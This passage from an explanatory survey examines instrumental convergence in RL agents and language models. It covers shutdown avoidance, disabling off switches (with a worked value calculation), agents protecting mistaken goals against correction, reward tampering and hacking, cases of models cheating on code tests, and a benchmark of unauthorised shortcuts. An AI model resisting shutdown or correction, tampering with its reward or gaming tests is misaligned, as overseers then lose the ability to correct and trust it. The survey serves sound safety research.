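| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If nearly all random goals make the agent easy to please, it will probably choose to eliminate an outcome, but if nearly all make it hard to please, it will probably choose to favour one. Both distributions of goals can meet Tarsney's conditions, so neither position can rank above the other.

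An observer can make a prediction by assuming a particular distribution of utilities. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent chooses to favour an outcome about 89% of the time. But this prediction depends on the assumed distribution as well as on the positions. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow's work, and argues that a case for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how an agent is built, how it learns and what environment it trains in.

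### When near-absolute power is within reach

The ranking problem does not arise for an agent with *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can produce every possible lottery, so no other position can be better for it, whatever its goal. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive.

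The agent may still have to take a risk to gain absolute power. Suppose success would let it secure an outcome worth 1, and failure would leave it with an outcome worth 0. It should try only if its chance of success is higher than the utility it expects without trying. If not trying means equal chances of the ten outcomes in the last table, the hard-to-please agent should try when its chance of success is above 10%, and the easy-to-please agent only when it is above 90%. An observer can predict that both would accept absolute power if they could have it without risk, but not that both would gamble for it. Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chances are poor and failure would leave it worse off. He expects his results to be much less predictive in a world where many agents hold power and none can hope to dominate.

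An agent can also gain power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. If a group of friends are ordering a pizza and all would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he does not work out when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

### Which results need later choices

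Gallow's even odds between two actions and his bias towards predictable results hold for a single choice. The problem of ranking positions without knowing the goal also arises in a single choice. Suppose an agent chooses between getting outcome 1 for certain and an equal chance of outcomes 1, 2 and 3. If two of the three, picked at random, are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the certain outcome is better two thirds of the time. If only one is worth 1, the certain outcome is better one third of the time. Gallow gets even odds here only because he assumes that values above and below the average are equally likely, an assumption Tarsney does not make.

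The biases towards more choices and towards preserving desires arise only when there is a later choice, and so does any advantage in power on Tarsney's measures. A position with no choices left offers exactly one lottery, so it cannot offer everything another position does and more. The commenter was therefore right that single choices miss what instrumental convergence is about. But later choices give an agent a reason to protect its survival or gather resources only if those choices depend on survival or resources, and in the roulette game they depend on pulling the trigger.

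## How the framing treats shutdown, goal change and reward

Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe death differently. Building a reinforcement-learning model involves similar decisions, some of which determine whether an agent in the model will resist shutdown, protect its goal or interfere with its reward.

### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually puts the boundary between the two well inside a robot's or person's body. A can-collecting robot's motors, sensors and battery belong to its environment, as a person's muscles and skeleton would, and the agent is only the part that chooses actions. The boundary depends on what the agent controls rather than what it knows, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's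 cube works and still be unable to solve it.

The source of reward is also outside the agent, even if a computer inside the robot calculates it. Sutton and Barto place it there because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. But the agent's actions may still affect the source, just as the robot cannot fill its battery at will but can drive to the charger.

The boundary also limits which instrumental subgoals a model can represent. An agent can pursue a subgoal only if it concerns something in the state that the agent's actions can change. The battery's charge, an off switch and the computer that calculates rewards can all be part of the state. The agent's goal and its way of choosing actions are normally fixed parts of the model, so the agent cannot protect or change them unless the modeller adds that possibility.

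### Shutdown and the sign of the reward

Suppose shutdown is a terminal state with a reward of 0 at every step, and an agent earns r at every step while it is running. With a discount factor of γ, continuing is worth r/(1 − γ) and shutdown is worth 0. If γ is 0.9 and r is 1, continuing is worth 10, so the agent avoids shutdown. If r is −1, continuing is worth −10, so the agent seeks shutdown.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. In a task that can end, the agent collects the constant only until the task ends. Designers often give an agent in a maze a reward of −1 per step, so that it leaves as quickly as possible. If they added 2 to each reward, the agent's best policy would be never to leave.

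The same thing happens if the can-collecting robot gets an off switch. With the earlier numbers, it searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. Now subtract a running cost from its reward at every step until it switches itself off:

| Running cost per step | Battery high | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.24 | Search | Recharge |
| Between 1.24 and 2 | Search | Switch off |
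| Above 2 | Switch off | Switch off |

Without the off switch, none of these costs would change the robot's best policy.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows the same reversal in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and receives no further observation. They prove that dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a terminal state with a reward of 0, even though nobody explicitly assigned death that value. A version of the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards range from 0 to 1. If rewards instead range from −1 to 0, death becomes the best possible outcome.

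They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, add that an agent that shuts itself down at the first opportunity is not very useful. They also show that a tendency to shut down can be fragile. A tiny change to the environment can add a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, and the agent may go there instead.

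The sign of r matters only because shutdown has a reward of 0. If shutdown had a reward of d at every step, the agent would avoid it when r was greater than d. In Turner and colleagues' corollary about shutdown, its reward is random like any other state's, so adding a constant to every reward, including shutdown's, would make no difference.

An agent that has a positive r and can disable its off switch may have no reason to do so if disabling it means giving up reward now and γ is low. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and its operator has a 10% chance of switching it off after each step. At γ = 0.9, carrying on as normal is worth about 5.3. If the agent can disable the switch by spending one step without reward, doing so is worth 8.1, even with the usual 10% risk during that step. At γ = 0.5, carrying on is worth about 1.8 and disabling the switch only 0.9.

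### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Operators often want to stop a robot for a while and then let it carry on learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside. Not counting the time it takes to walk out, working outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which its operators did not intend.

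Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than as an event in the environment. The operator's signal forces the agent to take certain actions, as if it had chosen them. Whether the interruption affects what the agent learns depends on its learning rule.

Q-learning's update uses the stored value of the best action in the next state. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next. If an operator forces a bad action in the next state, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the move that led there, while Q-learning lowers its estimate only for the forced action.

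"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives an example in which an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by also visiting a second state. In the second state, an interruption can force it to take an action that earns 0. With γ at 0.5, staying put is worth 1.8. Visiting the second state is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. A Sarsa agent learns to avoid the second state, and so avoids the interruptions. A Q-learner learns to go there, as if no one would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa also learns to go there if its updates use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

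The Q-learning theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state and that interruptions leave it enough chances to try every action. It therefore covers carrying a robot indoors and restarting it, but not shutting it down permanently. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning values for actions.

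Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. If operators stop a robot every night at 2 a.m., they probably want it to finish its errand or put down what it is carrying before then. A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do either by that time.

### Which goal judges the future

Omohundro and Bostrom both list preserving one's goal among the convergent instrumental subgoals. A standard MDP cannot represent a choice between keeping a goal and changing it, because it has only one reward function. The maximum in the Bellman optimality equation also assumes that the agent will act optimally for that same reward function at every later step, so no current action can change the goal it pursues later.

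*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that chooses, at each step, both how to act on the world and which goal to have next. Its example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets the program send a command that changes its goal to one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

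Whether the program uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it scores 0.5 per move on average and γ is 0.9. If it sends the command, it makes one last proper move at the same time, but after the change it plays carelessly and scores 0 by its original goal.

| Type of agent | Goal that judges the future | Who it expects to choose later moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
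|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because it will then be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that changing its goal will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its actual choices optimal by its original goal. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) was weaker because it assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain.

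Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents that judge the future by their present goals and foresee how a change would affect their later choices. Gallow's bias towards preserving desires depends on the same kind of evaluation. But the realistic agent has the same reason to protect a wrong goal as a right one, so it will resist designers who try to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop exploring or learning if either lowers its expected score.

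### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It can do everything the goal requires while it has the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

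In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, and stops on the second day. On their view, she never acts irrationally while she has the goal.

The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They answer that instrumental rationality does not forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal that they will no longer have when they fail. The critic responds that what makes an agent irrational is not taking a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it still has the goal when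 it fails.

The critic has the better argument if having a goal includes caring about whether it is achieved later. Pressing the button is then a means to finishing the wall on the second day, just as buying paint on the first day is. To treat the button differently, Southan, Ward and Semler need an idea of a goal that doesn't include this concern. Another commenter objects that this separates goals from desires. Southan replies that a superintelligence might not care about things as people do, so the instrumental convergence thesis should not assume that it will.

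Other replies put the dispute in terms of what an agent maximises. Let Vₜ(sₜ) be how well the state at time t satisfies the goal that the agent has at that time. An agent could maximise either of these sums:

Σ V₀(sₜ), which judges every future state by the goal it has now

Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which judges each state by the goal it will have then

The first agent presses the button, while the second, like the hedonistic chess program, would rather switch to an easier goal. Southan says the argument assumes neither, because it is about what rationality requires, not what an agent will do.

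In another of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday and declines cake on Tuesday. Southan says that she fails by "the goal" but not by "her goal", because she no longer has it when she declines. Dropping the goal therefore leads to no failures, just as keeping it would. But if keeping a goal carried even a small risk of failure, an agent that tried to minimise failures counted this way would do better to drop it. The agent would then have a reason to drop every difficult goal.

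Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems may protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The dispute is over whether rationality alone requires agents to keep their goals. Predicting what a particular system will do requires knowing how it evaluates the future, and calling the system rational doesn't specify that.

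### When the reward itself is a target

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. The rats pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses this as an example of *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task.

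*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a general-purpose agent's rewards is part of the agent's environment, so the agent could tamper with it. Reinforcement-learning theory usually assumes that an agent can raise its reward only by changing the part of the world that the reward is supposed to measure. Suppose honest work earns at most 1 per step, while an agent that spends two unrewarded steps breaking into the computer can give itself 5 per step afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10 and tampering is worth 0.81 × 50 = 40.5, so an agent that maximises the reward it receives should tamper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that uses the same comparison for any agent that can lock in a higher reward than it could earn honestly.

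An ordinary MDP can represent the break-in as a profitable course of action but not as cheating, because the reward the agent receives defines the goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use two reward functions. The *observed* reward is the number the agent receives, and the *intended* reward is the one its designers wanted it to pursue. Tampering raises the observed reward without necessarily raising the intended one.

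One example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
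|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, knowing that a correction would change what it does later | Avoids the user and the special squares, and gathers rocks |
| Its present reward function, planning as if it would always keep it | Passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| What the user wants, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds |

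The first agent cares about the reward number, while the second cares about what its reward function measures. If neither could reach the user or the special squares, both would gather rocks, and their behaviour would look the same. The second agent doesn't tamper to get a higher number, because it judges that plan by how many rocks would end up in the goal area. But it also protects its goal even if that goal is mistaken, so this helps the designers only if the reward function measures the right thing.

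The third agent accepts the correction for the same reason that the Q-learner accepts interruptions. It plans as if its goal would stay the same, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may lead naturally to agents of this kind, and some variants of Sarsa to agents of the second kind.

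The fourth agent has an incentive to accept corrections because they give it information about its goal. It might also seek that information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user. It relies on its designers to specify how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may ignore a correction that it should have learned from.

An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. The realistic chess program has no reason to change its goal of earning reward for wins, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out its altering the chessboard program to get high scores without winning.

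Reward tampering is narrower than *reward hacking*, which covers any unintended way of getting reward. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited badly chosen rewards but didn't interfere with how they were calculated. Tampering usually takes several unrewarded steps before it produces any reward, so it needs foresight. *MONA* (2025) tests whether shorter-sighted training prevents such multi-step reward hacking.

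### An agent inside its environment

Modellers add each way an agent might affect itself to these models separately. Critics of the separate-agent picture think the problem is more fundamental, because a real agent is a physical part of the world and the computation that chooses its actions follows the same laws as everything else. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the resulting problems *embedded agency*.

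*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind. A Mars rover, by contrast, might damage the computer that controls it if it drives into a rock.

Agents also have difficulty learning about their own destruction, because they never observe it. Suppose an agent thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death at every step. If the agent survives 20 steps, it will put the probability of danger at about 11%, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero along the path it takes, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff,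 would kill it.

An obvious remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on AIXI and proved that its predictions can fail even in an environment that repeats the agent's last action, if an adversary picks the actions. A standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for environments without randomness. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself.

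Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version in which AIXI can reason about agents as powerful as itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. In the most extreme model they discuss, the agent is just a set of bits in the computer that runs its world. This model assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

The separate-agent picture can handle more of these problems than the video-game comparison suggests, because the state of an MDP can include the agent's memory, its hardware, its off switch and the computer that stores its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state could be that of the entire universe. If the model includes the rover's computer and treats its destruction as a terminal state, ordinary planning gives the rover a reason to steer around the rock. Partial damage is harder to represent. If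 a collision would leave the rover running but make its later decisions worse, the Bellman optimality equation overestimates what the rover can achieve after the crash, because it assumes the rover will still choose perfectly.

Other agents cause a similar difficulty when they respond to how an agent makes decisions, like the lender who refuses a loan to an agent it expects to keep the money. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes agents that predict their own behaviour along with the environment's, partly so they can use what they know about themselves to predict similar agents. The can-collecting robot doesn't need this, because it can't rewrite its own code and nobody in the office is trying to predict its decisions. A model that treats the battery as part of the environment and the choice of action as part of the agent therefore leaves out very little that matters.

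## From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern the policies that are optimal for a given reward function. Training also uses a reward function, but the resulting policy depends on what the learner tries, how its updates work and which situations it encounters. The learner may never find the best policy, or it may find one that is best in every training situation but goes wrong elsewhere, as happened with the agents that hoarded keys. Predicting what a trained agent will do therefore requires an argument connecting the training process to the agent's choices.

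### Agents that training can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal agent with any process that takes some settings and produces a choice. For example, the process might be a whole training run and the settings its reward function. The paper then examines how rearranging the settings changes the choice.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost eats the player at once, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. The rewards for these endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the ending with the highest reward dies only if the ghost ending is worth 10, so it survives in four of the six possible arrangements. An agent that picks the lowest reward also survives in four of the six. Both agents tend to survive because the player survives in two of the three endings,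 so an agent doesn't have to be good at getting reward to show this tendency. But its choice does have to respond to the rewards, since an agent that always walks into the ghost dies in all six arrangements.

A process is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if a rearrangement of the settings turns every case where it favours A into one where it favours B. Suppose there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same settings twice. Theorem 3.6 then states that, among all the arrangements of any given settings:

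number favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

The proof extends the swapping argument for the one-against-three fork. It also settles whether more swaps imply a stronger tendency, which Turner and colleagues had left open. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The theorem also covers imperfect learners. Suppose a learner playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge tries the five possible opening moves for a while, mostly repeating whichever looks best, and then settles on one. It may settle on the wrong move if it never tried the right one. Turner and Tadepalli show that the arrangements of rewards in which it is more likely to settle on one of four given moves still outnumber the others by at least 4 to 1.

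The theorem's prediction depends on which outcomes the settings can steer the agent between. In one version of the game, every opening move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the reward depends on the moves themselves, most arrangements lead the agent to one of the four fatal moves. Most lead it down the ladder if the reward depends instead on what is on the screen much later, because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one. So counting outcomes supports a prediction of survival only if training can steer the agent by long-run results.

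The same reasoning applies to leaving the first room. An agent that could reach any possible screen after 1,000 steps would leave under most reward functions, since nearly all of those screens are outside the room. Actual learners may not be able to leave. DQN, a 2015 method that learned to play many Atari games, doesn't explore well enough to get out of the first room, so rearranging the treasure rewards can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli compare it with a learner that can explore three more rooms, one of which leads to a sword. If that learner stays in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave.

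Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning methods are generally more retargetable, and so will tend to train agents that seek power. The game supports part of this, since the reward can steer a learner that explores better to more outcomes. But retargetability also lets developers choose the outcome. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a reward for staying at the starting point would teach any reasonable learner to stay there. The "most" settings in their result still include many that no developer would choose. Thorstad counts this result among the power-seeking theorems he criticises.

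### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that an agent could have learned. They call a goal *training-compatible* if everything the agent does in the states it visited during training is optimal for that goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and getting to the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

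Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states ahead of it, including shutdown, came up in training, so training doesn't constrain their rewards, and every rearrangement of those rewards gives another goal compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if the agent could reach n states and keep returning to them, and its discount factor is high enough, then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This lower bound is 75% for three such states and 99% for 99.

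In their proof, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but collects a state's reward each time it returns to that state. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can go straight to a state and stay there, the discounted total is ten times that state's reward. Shutdown can then be best only if its reward is at least ten times as large as the state's. Swapping the two rewards makes continuing better than shutting down, and there is one such swap for each of the n states.

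In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, a terminal state gives its reward at every later step. Suppose the agent can stay in any of three states besides shutdown, γ is 0.9, and rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best for one goal in four if it gives its reward forever, and for one in 4,000 if it gives it only once. The theorem guarantees only that shutdown is best for at most a quarter of goals.

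Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Several of these conditions are demanding. Negative rewards can make shutdown attractive, as they did for the can-collecting robot with a large penalty for operating. An agent that declines to shut down could often return to its usual work, where training does constrain its goal. The theorem also requires that shutdown be new to the agent. If developers had trained it to shut down on request, every goal compatible with that training would have to make shutting down the best choice in those cases, and a random rearrangement might not preserve this property.

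The random draw is the hardest assumption to defend. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* points out that a model's initial strategies can heavily influence what it learns. The goals of the agents that hoarded keys, for example, were not drawn at random from all those that fitted their training. Krakovna and Kramar's result is a better guide than a count over all goals because it removes the goals that training rules out, but it still requires knowing how training selects among the rest.

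### Whether reward becomes the goal

Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that it is a mistake to think of reward as a goal.

His essay is about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. A basic version of the update is:

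θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the numbers that define the network, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The return G and the step size α set how far to go. The return therefore affects how the network changes, but the network doesn't have to represent the return or aim for it.

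Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever processing led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot cares about tidying and later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because that would train it to press buttons instead. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses reward over a finished task when it can't have both. He doesn't expect training to produce such an agent by default.

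One objection is that training selects agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the target in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't aim to do that.

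Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the policy with the highest return don't settle the matter either, because they generally require the learner to try every action in every state many times. Turner notes that a real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that some agents, such as AIXI, pursue reward by design.

This argument weakens predictions that trained agents will seize control of their own reward, but it has much less effect on predictions that they will seek power. In a note to the essay, Quintin Pope writes that an AI system would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Any agent with a lasting goal of its own could want control for that reason, whether or not the goal is reward.

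In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that sometimes cheated on the tests meant to check its code. Turner replies in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that such a model finds an unintended way to pass the task, which differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He also points to an experiment at Anthropic that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

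Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments, which was that an agent would learn about reward too late for it to become the main goal, much as people come to care about their friends before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already thinks about reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

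His distinction can be hard to apply because people disagree about what counts as part of the reward function. One commenter mentions a model that was asked to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to show zero. Another replies that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward and not part of the reward function. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes two other things that people call reward hacking. One is training that reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, and the other is a model cheating on a task described in its prompt. A third commenter on Turner's essay suggests that models such as OpenAI's o3 aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, but don't aim for the reward signal itself.

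*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when training would favour thinking about reward. In the model, each attempt at a task relies either on a habit suited to that task or on reasoning about how the attempt will be graded. A habit may improve only with practice on similar tasks, while skill at working out what a grader rewards may carry over to many others. If reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the habits do, training on a wide enough variety of tasks makes it dominant, even if it was rare at first.

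The model leaves out a great deal. For example, it treats the two ways of working as entirely separate skills. Nobody has yet measured its main quantities in a real training run. But the essay that presents the model reports that reasoning about reward has emerged naturally in practice, and developers train current language models on a wide variety of tasks. The model is therefore a serious reply to Turner's original argument, which considered agents that learned one task from scratch.

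Researchers also lack a reliable way to tell the possible motives apart. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a higher reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or pursuing it for its own sake.

### Single answers and long tasks

What a language model can learn from reward also depends on which consequences its training includes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model typically writes a response to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks the answer. Like training on human preferences, this is a contextual bandit if the whole response counts as one action.

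Such training can still teach a model to use means to an end. Checking a calculation halfway through a response earns no reward in itself but makes a correct answer more likely. But the benefit ends with the response. Money, extra computing power or protection from shutdown would not help the model with the next problem, so the training gives it no direct incentive to seek them.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent called ROME, describes training a model on long tasks. The model writes commands and receives their results over many turns, and the whole run gets one score. An early command can change files, install software or use up time, so it affects what later commands can do. ROME's training assigns credit to meaningful chunks of the interaction instead of single tokens.

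In an environment like this, staying in operation can be worth an extra step. Suppose a task takes 20 turns and the session has a 2% chance of closing on each turn. The agent would finish about 67% of the time. If it could spend one extra turn on a command that keeps the session open, it would finish 98% of the time. Once the agent had tried the command, training would tend to reinforce its use. Unless the trainers penalised unauthorised use, the agent would get the same score for finishing whether or not it was allowed to use the command.

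This reasoning suggests that training on long tasks is more likely to teach instrumental subgoals than training on single answers. The agent also has to discover the useful action, as the learner in Montezuma's Revenge has to find its way out of the first room. A model trained on single answers can still write about gaining resources or staying in operation, because its training data includes a lot of text about both.

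### What OLMo-3 wrote during training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models based on reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-replication, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate by comparing different models, because they also differ in their data, size and other training.

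*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same prompts to test 16 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different points in its training. The model's developers had trained it first on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GPT-4o scored each of the checkpoints' responses from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

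| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses, out of 76 | Share | Agreement between judges | Agreement if Gemini had flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example responses | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| Step 1050 | 14 | 18.4% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
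| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that instrumental responses rose early in reinforcement learning and later fell below their initial level. The fall is clearer than the rise. Most of the increase from 25.0% to 46.1% came from the preference pairs, before reinforcement learning began. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the rate at the start of reinforcement learning. The peak at step 200 may be noise, since it is six responses above the starting rate and the checkpoints on either side are at 34.2% and 38.2%.

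By the end of training, the rate was well below its level at both earlier stages. Two tests comparing the final model's scores with its scores after training on the example responses, prompt by prompt, gave p-values of 0.03 or less. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages. Differences in how harmful the prompts sounded did not explain the fall in the smaller model.

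The judging is a bigger problem. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, agreed on 68.75% of responses on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. The last column of the table, calculated from GPT-4o's results, shows how often they would have agreed if Gemini had never called a response instrumental. These figures are close to the actual agreement at every stage, so Gemini may have flagged very few responses throughout. If so, the rising agreement gives no independent support for the fall in instrumental responses. The trend depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and no human scored a sample to check it.

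Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens. If the later checkpoints reasoned longer before answering, more of their responses might have been cut off before reaching a plan that GPT-4o could score.

Even with perfect judges, the benchmark would measure only what a model writes in response to a description. Some prompts come close to requesting hidden plans. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and is instructed to include any steps that humans might not immediately notice. A lower score could mean that the model is less inclined to make such plans or only that it is less likely to write them down. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental reasoning. They are also what one might expect from training that rewards correct answers, because a model has no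 use for money or continued operation in such training.

### Shortcuts in simulated office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests what models do when they have tools. In each of its seven tasks, an agent works at a computer terminal with files, policy documents and small programs, and can either follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. For example, an agent that has to keep a cloud service within its budget can reduce the service's use and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involve overriding a maintenance freeze or interfering with the controls that will shut down a machine.

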